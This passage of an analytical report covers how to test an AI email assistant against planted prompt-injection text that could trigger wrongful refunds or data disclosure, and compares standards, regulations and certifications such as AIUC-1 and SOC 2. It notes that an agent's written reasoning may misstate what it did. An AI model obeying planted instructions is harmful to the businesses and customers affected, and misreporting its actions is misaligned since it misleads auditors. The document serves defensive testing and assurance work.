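| A sign that the provider changed the model | Staff approve all refunds, and the assistant loses access to delivery notes | The new model passes the full test |
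| A condition or the monitoring stops working | Staff approve all refunds | Someone repairs it and checks what happened in the meantime |

An assistant exactly at the tolerance would have at least one failure in 9.5% of months with 100 hostile emails, so one failure doesn't prove that the approval was a mistake. But the failure could be the first use of an attack text that works every time, which the shop can check by rerunning the email 100 times at 3 cents per run. Two or more failures in a month would happen by chance only about once in 18 years. If an attacker sends thousands of emails, several failures are possible even within the tolerance, but the shop should still suspend the assistant to stop the losses.

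Switching the assistant off altogether may be impractical, because answering 200,000 emails a month by hand, at two minutes each, would take about 40 full-time staff. Without access to refunds and order records, the assistant can still answer general questions about opening hours or return deadlines, and an attacker has much less to gain from it.

The approval should also expire on a fixed date, even if the component has not changed, because attackers will have found new methods. To renew it, the testers should sample recent customer emails, add the attack types that have appeared since the last test, and ask the signatory to accept the risk again based on the new figures.

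## What standards and regulators ask for

So far the shop has chosen every figure in its acceptance criterion itself, and it would not have found them in published standards or regulations. In biometric certification, an outside body sets both the limit and the confidence level. For language models, standards bodies and regulators have mostly published advice on how to run tests, without stating what result is good enough.

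### Seven texts compared

Two of the texts concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. NIST released the first, a draft called NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and introduced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, followed in July with *Best Practice*, its guidance for outside evaluators.

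The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives guidance on testing whole applications. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and ETSI EN 304 223 is a European standard for securing AI systems. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. PIC/S, an international cooperation scheme for medicines inspectors, published *Annex 22*, a 2025 draft of EU guidelines on AI in medicine manufacturing.

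| Text | Status | Repeated runs | Confidence level | Numerical tolerance | Testing by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary, draft | Weighed against cost | Error bars, no fixed level | None | Only fixed attacks in benchmarks |
| The network's guidance | Voluntary, July 2026 | Yes | Error bars, no fixed level | None | Left out |
| IMDA's starter kit | Voluntary, version 1.0 | Yes | Intervals across runs | Each organisation sets its own | Yes |
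| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published, used for certificates | No | No | None | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published | No | No | None | Security tests required, independent testers recommended |
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Law, high-risk rules apply from December 2027 | No | No | The provider sets thresholds | Systems must resist attacks, but the Act prescribes no test |
| PIC/S's Annex 22 | Draft | No, because outputs may not vary | "Adequate", no fixed level | At least as good as the process replaced | No |

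### Guidance written for benchmarks

A developer comparing two models needs to know which scores higher and whether the difference could be due to chance. A buyer deciding whether to accept a model also needs a pass mark, but there is little reason for guidance on benchmarks to include one. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked NIST to address the use of evaluations in acceptance decisions, because certifiers, regulators and insurers increasingly rely on evaluation results.

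According to ExecutiveGov, a NIST draft recommends reporting a confidence interval or standard error and qualifying any claims based on the results. NIST covers more advanced statistical methods in a separate report, AI 800-3. The draft also covers agent benchmarks such as AgentDojo, which contains planted instructions, but a good score against fixed attacks is weak evidence that a system will resist an attacker who adapts.

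NIST took comments on AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026, and the network still cited the January draft in July.

In August NIST published a draft of another document, AI 200-2, described in NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments. Each assessment consists of several "events", which produce data on different things the organisation wants to measure. The shop could make its hostile emails one event and its genuine customer emails another. Since the assessment follows the organisation's own objectives, the shop would still have to decide what failure rate it can accept. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

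The network gives more practical detail. It asks evaluators to run several trials per item, report uncertainty and, where possible, calculate how many items they need. It warns that outputs can vary even at temperature zero and that a provider may serve a degraded version of a model, so evaluators should record the provider and all settings. For risk assessment, it suggests worst-case statistics as an alternative to averages.

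However, the network's guidance doesn't cover most of the shop's test. It leaves out adversarial probing, measures of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and problems specific to agents that use tools. It also leaves out how to interpret results, including where to set a pass mark.

The network advises evaluators to use separate items for adjusting prompts and for the final result. That is sound advice, but its rule of thumb for a starting split, 70–80% for adjustment and 20–30% for the result, would also weaken the shop's test if followed literally. With 3,000 hostile emails, at most 900 would be left for counted trials, and 900 clean trials support a tolerance no lower than about 0.33%. The network acknowledges that the percentages are rough and that a large collection doesn't need so many items for adjustment. The shop should set aside its 2,995 emails first and write extra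 ones for adjusting the assistant.

### Singapore's starter kit

IMDA's starter kit comes closest to describing the shop's test. It draws on a pilot in which more than 30 companies took part in tests of real applications. The kit covers five risks, including data leakage and adversarial prompts, and treats indirect prompt injection separately from direct attacks. IMDA recommends using fixed test sets for known attacks and red teaming for unknown ones, repeating tests, and looking at the worst result as well as the average.

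The kit's terms differ from the shop's. IMDA's "output testing" treats the whole application as a closed box, as the shop's acceptance test does. Its "component testing" examines one part, such as an input filter, often to find out why the application failed.

In one of the pilot's tests, the firm Prism Eval attacked the customer service chatbot of Singapore's Changi Airport. Its program adapted to the chatbot's replies by rewriting each attack. The airport and the testers chose six kinds of bad behaviour to look for, including misinformation and social engineering. The shop would have to add wrongful refunds, which a general list of harmful content probably wouldn't include.

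IMDA tells each organisation to set its own pass mark, because a medical diagnosis application needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service. The amount of testing should depend on how severe and how likely the harm is. By IMDA's factors, the email assistant needs a lot of testing because it faces the public, accepts any text, can trigger payments and handles too many emails for staff to check them all.

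IMDA's suggested test sizes can reveal common faults, but they are much too small to show that failures are as rare as the shop requires. IMDA advises at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one, with more edge cases where the risk is higher. If 200 prompts produce no failures, the failure probability could still be 1.5%, fifteen times the shop's tolerance.

A footnote on rare failures contains an error. It says that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts. With that many prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is only

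1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Reaching 99.99% confidence takes about 92,100 prompts. If an application fails 0.01% of the time, a team that followed the footnote would have a 37% chance of seeing no failures. It would then be almost certain of a bound its test did not support.

IMDA's confidence intervals also need care. They describe variation across runs, so they cover prediction noise but not the uncertainty about new emails.

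### ISO and ETSI standards

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages AI. The company must assign responsibilities, assess risks, and define and document how it tests its systems, but it chooses the test criteria itself.

If the shop had set a tolerance of 10% instead of 0.1%, it would have needed only 29 clean trials, and an assistant that fails on 5% of hostile emails would pass 23% of the time. An auditor might question such a lax limit, but no number in the standard rules it out. The certificate is useful evidence that somebody is responsible for testing and keeps records, but a buyer still needs the component's test results.

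The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers the testing of AI systems. Part 2, a technical specification from 2025, explains how to apply the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software-testing standards to AI. The programme for the series also includes parts on red teaming and on generative systems that answer text prompts with text. Such standards can help a buyer and a supplier agree on how to plan and document a test. They are unlikely to set a single tolerance, because the same methods have to serve products as different as a translation tool and a medical device.

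ETSI, a European standards body, published the standard EN 304 223 in December 2025. It is based on a British government code of practice and covers security from design to the end of a system's life, including threats such as indirect prompt injection. It requires developers to test a model or system as part of a security assessment before release, and operators to test the system before deployment. ETSI recommends independent testers with relevant skills.

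The shop would therefore have to test its assistant under the ETSI standard even if the developer had already tested the model. This makes sense because the developer never saw the shop's refund tool or instructions. But the standard sets no minimum number of trials, so a supplier could try each attack once and truthfully report that it had tested security.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The systems must also resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour, for example with inputs designed to cause mistakes.

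The consistency requirement applies to the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so it allows random outputs. A component that words every reply differently can still be consistent if its failure rate stays within its limit.

Article 9 is more explicit about probability. It requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. A criterion like the shop's, with a failure probability fixed before the test, fits that description. But the provider chooses the threshold, and neither article sets a confidence level. A provider could therefore claim to meet a 0.1% failure threshold after 100 trials without a failure.

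The shop's assistant is probably not a high-risk system. The Act's list includes uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits, but not refunds for online purchases. A bank that used a similar assistant to decide on loans to individuals would have to comply.

Harmonised standards are meant to explain what "appropriate" requires in practice. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them, with separate drafts for accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) and for cybersecurity (prEN 18282). Once the European Commission lists one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that any system meeting it also meets the matching parts of the law.

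The Commission first asked for the standards by April 2025, but in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC were aiming for the end of 2026. This delay was a main reason the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, postponed the high-risk rules. According to IntuitionLabs, the latest dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list (originally August 2026) and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices (originally August 2027). A provider that tests a system before the standards are ready has to choose its own metrics, and may have to repeat the work if the standards require different ones.

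### The draft ban in medicine manufacturing

Europe's medicines regulators proposed keeping systems whose outputs vary out of critical work, rather than asking manufacturers to measure how often such systems fail.

The European Medicines Agency's inspectors drafted Annex 22 with PIC/S, according to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*. GMP, or good manufacturing practice, is the set of rules for making medicines. PIC/S applies the draft to AI models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models must be static, meaning they can't keep learning during use, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs always give identical outputs.

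Under the draft, models whose outputs may vary "should not be used in critical GMP applications", and neither should generative AI or large language models. Manufacturers may use them for less critical work if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the outputs are suitable.

The consultation draft of Annex 22 is still the current text. The consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026). In February 2026, EMA expected a final version by the end of the year, but by June its *Final Minutes* (2026) gave early 2027 as the expected date. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still described the text as a consultation draft whose wording might change.

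The draft gives no reason for the ban, but a trade site's guide, GMP Insiders' *Annex 22 Draft*, attributes it to the need for reproducibility and control in medicine manufacturing. If a faulty batch reaches patients, an investigator will want to rerun the decision that approved it and get the same answer, which many hosted language models can't guarantee.

### Why a deterministic model still needs a statistical test

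PIC/S also requires enough test data to calculate the results "with adequate statistical confidence", both overall and for each subgroup. Deterministic models need this much data too, because the ban on random variation in predictions doesn't remove noise in the data. A camera system may always give the same result for the same picture of a vial and still miss one defect in fifty.

In Pharmaceutical Online, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a medicine manufacturer that used an AI tool to rate the risk of production incidents, with its quality team approving each rating. Months later, a review found that the tool had rated every incident from one site as medium or low, though some should have been high. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, and the other site did packaging, so the words it relied on were missing. Fixing the output for each input would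 not have prevented the error, but testing each site separately, as the draft's rule on subgroups suggests, probably would have.

The ban on language models doesn't follow from the two technical conditions either. A frozen model that runs at temperature zero on batch-invariant software gives identical outputs for identical inputs, so it is both static and deterministic, but it would still be open to planted text.

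Other parts of the draft are harder for language models to meet. Test data must be independent of the training data, and the system must record which features of the input led to a decision and, where applicable, how confident the model was. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that these requirements clash with how language models work. Users don't know what text the model learned from, its explanations may be rationalisations, and its token probabilities don't measure whether a statement is true. If regulators lifted the ban but kept these clauses, many language models would still not qualify.

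### A tolerance taken from the process replaced

The draft sets no numerical limit, but manufacturers can derive one from its clause headed "No decrease", which requires acceptance criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. The manufacturer therefore has to measure how well its staff or existing machines do the job.

For ordinary mistakes with genuine customers, the shop could use this rule. If its clerks mishandle 3% of refund requests, the assistant may mishandle at most 3%. The rule is hard to apply to planted text. A clerk who finds a sentence telling language models to issue a refund will almost never obey it, so the clerks' failure rate would be close to zero, and no practical number of trials could show that the assistant matches it. The shop could instead compare total wrongful refunds, including those where a customer lies to a clerk,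 but the total might then fail to reveal a weakness that attackers can exploit at will.

PIC/S also lets a manufacturer test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The manufacturer must then train that person, monitor how consistently they perform and keep records, which may mean reviewing every output. Bhandari considers this harder than the testing, since most teams have more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

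### Objections to the ban, and the regulators' response

The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE) asked regulators to allow models with stochastic outputs in critical work if manufacturers evaluate them rigorously and justify their use based on risk. ISPE (2025) also objected to classifying every use as either critical or non-critical. Existing international guidance treats risk as a matter of degree, and the regulators' draft doesn't explain what counts as a "direct impact". A cautious company might therefore avoid AI where the regulators would allow it.

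The most detailed argument is in Klimas's blog post on the society's website, *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output in a Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP)*. Klimas points out that people can also give different answers to the same input. Inspectors who look for particles in vials of sterile medicine sometimes miss a defect they would catch on another day. The industry measures this by having them inspect a known set of vials repeatedly and calculating how often they reject each one. A machine may replace them if it does at least as well on such a test. Klimas proposes qualifying AI the same way, with a set of difficult cases, limits based on the possible harm, and regular requalification.

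This shows that medicine regulators can already work with failure probabilities, so the variation itself is a weak reason for a ban. The comparison with people is less convincing for security, because attackers adapt to avoid detection and particles in a vial don't. A mistake by one inspector affects only the vials that person checks, while the same model may run at every site and repeat its mistake at all of them. Klimas accepts that AI failures can be more abrupt and more systemic than human ones, and would consider excluding some uses, such as irreversible decisions to release a batch and automatic controls without an independent check.

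The regulators are now reconsidering their focus on whether a model is deterministic. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the European Medicines Agency's group of manufacturing inspectors, said in an interview for *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026) that the drafters would decide whether the text could focus instead on a model's impact and how to reduce the risks.

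The agency held a workshop on the question on 30 June and 1 July. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, it asked experts what evidence would show that guardrails (controls placed around a model) are reliable enough, and how to keep that evidence valid when the model changes. It also asked whether some critical decisions should remain off limits whatever the safeguards, and whether Annex 22 should cover tampering or leave it to the existing rules for computer systems. If the final text allows language models but doesn't cover attacks, a manufacturer could meet its acceptance criteria without ever testing the model on a document that contains planted text.

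## What auditors examine and what their certificates say

If the shop buys its email assistant from a supplier, the supplier may offer an auditor's report or a certificate as evidence that the assistant is secure. Some of these documents come from an audit of controls, in which the auditor checks whether an organisation has suitable safeguards and follows them. Others come from a behaviour test, in which a tester runs the component and counts its failures.

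A supplier can do well in an audit of controls and badly in a behaviour test, or the reverse. Its staff may approve every change and keep complete logs while its assistant obeys 5% of planted texts, which a behaviour test would expose. Another supplier's assistant may pass a demanding test in March, and then an engineer may swap the model in April without telling anyone, which an audit of controls would expose.

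The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, makes a similar distinction. In a confirmatory assessment, the assessor examines how a developer ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions. In a robustness assessment, the assessor applies independent methods. For the email assistant, a confirmatory assessor would check the record of the 2,995 trials and perhaps rerun a few from their stored seeds. These checks would not reveal an attack type missing from the original list, but a robustness assessor who wrote new hostile emails might find it.

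### How auditors sample records

Auditors rarely check every transaction. Suppose a shop's staff must approve each refund above $50, and the shop paid 10,000 such refunds last year. The auditor picks some at random and checks each record for an approval. Auditors call a missing approval a deviation, and the highest rate they can accept is the tolerable deviation rate. This rate is equivalent to the tolerance in an acceptance criterion, and the arithmetic is the same. If 59 randomly chosen refunds all have an approval, the auditor can be 95% confident that staff skipped fewer than 5% of approvals.

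An auditor can often accept a 5% rate of missing approvals, because a missing approval isn't itself a loss. Most of the unapproved refunds were probably correct, and the shop's code still caps the amount. But every failure in the shop's security test is a wrongful refund or a disclosure, so a sample of 59 would be far too small.

The auditor's records also contain few attacks, because hostile emails are rare. Auditors can use the sample to check how staff handled ordinary work, but someone has to attack the assistant to find out how it handles planted text.

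### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors can give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to give a positive opinion, for example that the controls worked in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less, mainly asking questions and analysing figures, and reports only that nothing suggested a material problem. American accountants call the first an examination and the second a review. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) is revising its standards for both. According to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*, the comment period closed on 30 June 2026 and the changes are not yet final.

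Reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance, but it is not a statistical confidence level. An auditor may use 95% to choose how many refunds to sample, then weigh the result alongside interviews, system settings and other evidence. The final opinion doesn't include a percentage. Limited assurance is easier to misread because its wording, "nothing came to our attention", sounds like a clean test. A buyer can't convert either statement into a bound on the failure probability without knowing the number of trials and their results.

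Many business customers ask their software suppliers for a SOC 2 report. An accountant examines the supplier's controls against criteria published by the AICPA, covering subjects such as security and confidentiality. A Type I report covers the design of those controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, which Fini, a vendor of AI agents, puts at six to twelve months. For the email assistant, a good Type II report could show that only authorised engineers changed the refund code, but not how often planted text succeeds.

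### AIUC-1

A newer certificate, AIUC-1, combines both kinds of work. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched the standard in 2025. Its full requirements accompany AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The July release has 51 active requirements. These are the ones that matter most to the shop:

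| Requirement | What the supplier must do | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A006 | Prevent personal data from leaking through outputs and logs | Controls |
| B001 | Test resistance to attacks, including prompt injection, at least quarterly | Behaviour |
| C012 | Have outside experts test for other high-risk outputs on the supplier's own list of risks, at least every three months | Behaviour |
| D003 | Restrict the agent's tools to approved actions, with rate limits and transaction caps | Controls |
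| D004 | Have outside experts test for unauthorised tool use, at least every three months | Behaviour |
| E004 | Name someone to approve changes to the model, its main instructions or its guardrails | Controls |

AIUC uses an unauthorised refund as one of its examples. The supplier shows the auditor how it restricts the payment tool, what limits apply and what the tool's records contain. Testers then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions or read restricted data. The final report gives the acceptance criteria, the findings, any repairs and the remaining risk. The organisation that deploys the agent, here the shop, still has to decide whether it can accept that risk.

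AIUC recommends using records of inputs, tool commands and results as evidence of what an agent did, rather than the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its decision. An auditor who read only the reasoning could conclude that the email assistant had checked an order when it had never used the lookup tool.

The first certificate takes about four to eight weeks, according to Schellman, an assessment firm. AIUC's staff first look for gaps in the supplier's safeguards and help close them. An accredited outside auditor then assesses the controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests. AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate, which lasts twelve months as long as the technical tests take place at least every three months (Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*).

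According to the auditing firm Sensiba, AIUC also updates the standard every quarter to keep up with new research and incidents. In early 2026, for example, AIUC merged its separate requirement for change approvals into E004. Two certificates issued six months apart may therefore cover different requirements, so a buyer should check which version of the standard the auditor used.

### The numbers that AIUC-1 leaves open

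The requirements and controls in the July release set how often testing must happen, but no minimum number of trials, pass mark or confidence level. AIUC requires suppliers to document test results and track repairs, but doesn't state there how many successful attacks would make a supplier lose its certificate. A separate evidence list in AIUC's public registry gives more detail on what auditors collect. Buyers can also ask for the test plan.

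The only performance figure in the controls is AIUC's example of a change that should need approval, a 10% rise or fall in evaluation results. That is far too coarse for rare failures. If an edit raised the email assistant's failure probability from 0.1% to 5%, its pass rate would drop only from 99.9% to 95%. Many such edits would need approval anyway, because AIUC separately lists new models, material changes to the main instructions and changes to guardrails.

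Suppliers' announcements do include test counts. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, says its certification involved thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. KPMG (2026) announced in August that its platform aIQ Capture had undergone more than 900 technical tests on subjects including hallucinations, content safety and prompt injection.

A buyer needs to know the number of tests for each subject. If a quarter of 900 tests involved prompt injection and none of those attacks succeeded, the 225 clean trials would show only that the failure probability is below about 1.3%, a limit thirteen times the shop's tolerance. That bound holds only if the 225 attacks were independent and resembled those the shop expects.

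Regular retests help most when a component gets much worse. Suppose the assistant's failure probability rises to 1% the day after a quarterly test. With 100 hostile emails a month, it would fail about three times before the next test. That test, with 225 new trials, would catch at least one failure 90% of the time. But if the probability rose only to 0.3%, still three times the tolerance, the same test would find no failures about half the time.

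### Reading a certificate

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. He warns that a vague scope such as "the agent" usually means the certificate won't cover what the buyer uses. The supplier decides which agent to submit and has a reason to choose one that will pass.

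Suppose the supplier's certificate dates from March. The shop could compare it with the assistant it plans to run in September:

| Item | Covered in March | The shop's assistant | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Version 4.1 | Version 4.3 | Ask whether the latest quarterly test used 4.3 |
| Tools | Order lookup | Order lookup and refunds | Treat refunds as untested |
| Data | Invented orders | Real orders with delivery notes | Test for disclosures from the notes |
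| Attack tests | 200 chat messages from users | Text planted in emails | Run the full test on hostile emails |
| Result | "Passed" | At most 0.1% failures | Ask for the number of trials and failures |

The shop could learn almost nothing about wrongful refunds from this certificate, even if it is accurate. It would be more useful as evidence that the supplier limits access to customer records, if those controls haven't changed.

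Zeltser also tells buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He singles out the standard's safety and society requirements, some of which a supplier can meet with documents alone. For instance, the main evidence for the requirement to prevent misuse in cyberattacks is test results from the company that developed the underlying model. Those results do not cover any instructions or tools the supplier has added since.

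AIUC's process allows a supplier to repair its agent and try again, so the shop should also ask how many attempts failed before the clean result and whether each attempt used new attacks.

AIUC itself advises financial institutions not to treat a supplier's certificate as proof that their own use of an agent is safe. It gives the same advice about an assessment of the underlying model alone and about an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers only how the supplier manages AI.

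### Joining AIUC-1 to SOC 2

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). A buyer could receive both an accountant's opinion on the supplier's controls and the results of attacks on the supplier's agent.

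The buyer should still read the two parts separately. The accountant gives the SOC 2 opinion under professional standards that took decades to develop. AIUC wrote the agent standard, runs its tests and chooses which auditors may work on it. A clean SOC 2 opinion would not make a small or badly designed attack test any stronger.

The AICPA is also revising SOC 2. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) gives 15 January 2027 as the deadline for comments on the new criteria. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) reports that in November the AICPA also proposed changes to the rules for describing the examined system. This second proposal may help buyers of AI agents more if it leads suppliers to describe models and tools precisely.

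KPMG expects the new criteria to be simpler and to cover emerging technologies such as AI. The criteria are unlikely to set a maximum failure rate for prompt injection, because accountants also use them for payroll services and data centres.

### What governments request or require

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories agreed to voluntary standards that include independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems (The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026)).

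The accord has four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as telling companies to police themselves.

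According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), six of the companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) agreed in December to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before agreeing on the standards that those auditors will presumably use.

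Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes Illinois's new law as the first in the country to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

The British government has focused on the supply of competent auditors. In its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (September 2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced a consortium to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for people who assess AI systems. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

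The American measures apply to the companies that develop the most advanced models. If the shop's assistant runs on one of those models, an audit may show that the developer has sound procedures for testing and releasing the model, but the auditor will not have seen the shop's refund tool.

### Who audits the auditors

Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, supports outside assessment but argues in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord has a large gap because it doesn't define who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them, but the objection doesn't depend on her motives.

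Desai gives the example of an evaluator who helps design a company's controls and then reports favourably on them. AIUC's process carries some of this risk, since its staff help suppliers close gaps before AIUC tests their agents. The outside auditor provides a partial check. Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited, says it assesses the controls without giving advice. But AIUC itself runs the attacks, the part of the work most relevant to prompt injection.

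Zeltser sees a wider conflict of interest, because AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Suppliers also choose and pay their auditors, who compete for repeat business. He compares this to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave many of them inflated ratings.

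AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. That argument depends on AIUC paying the claims. Mindgard, which sells AI security services, reports in *AIUC-1 Explained* that AIUC earns commission on a partner insurer's policies and doesn't carry the full risk. Even an insurer that paid every claim could raise the premium for a risky agent instead of refusing a certificate, and it would lose nothing over a leaked address if the customer never made a claim.

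AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance. It also warns that if the industry relies on a few providers or test methods, many organisations could share the same false confidence. For example, if every certified agent were tested against the same set of attacks, an attack missing from that set might work on all of them.

AIUC accredits its own auditors, whereas other certification systems have outside supervision. ISO/IEC sets competence and impartiality rules for the bodies that certify companies' AI management, as described in iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, and accreditation bodies can check that certifiers follow these rules. American accountants review one another's work, and the Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA has given these reviewers new guidance on risks in SOC 2 engagements. Zeltser complains that promises of "fast and easy" audits have damaged SOC 2's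 credibility, which may be why the reviewers needed this guidance.

Some firms separate their services. PwC UK (2025) launched formal assurance over AI controls as a service separate from its advice on AI risk and its testing of AI tools. Because it sells all three, a buyer should still ask which of them the supplier has bought.

An independent auditor may also lack some of the skills the job requires. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand attacks and model behaviour, while assurance professionals know how to assess controls and evidence, and neither skill is enough for the whole task. An accountant might verify that a supplier ran 200 attack tests without noticing that all 200 used the same technique.

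The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, doubts that auditors' independence and competence would be enough. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most serious risks and protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An honest and skilled auditor would not have solved this, because the law determined what the audit covered.

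The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise than a purely internal review. But it remains hard to design tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

The shop can avoid some of these problems by hiring the attack testers itself. The testers would then answer to the shop, which would choose the hostile emails, the tolerance and the number of trials. It would still have to rely on the supplier's auditor for controls it can't inspect, such as limits on who may change the supplier's code.
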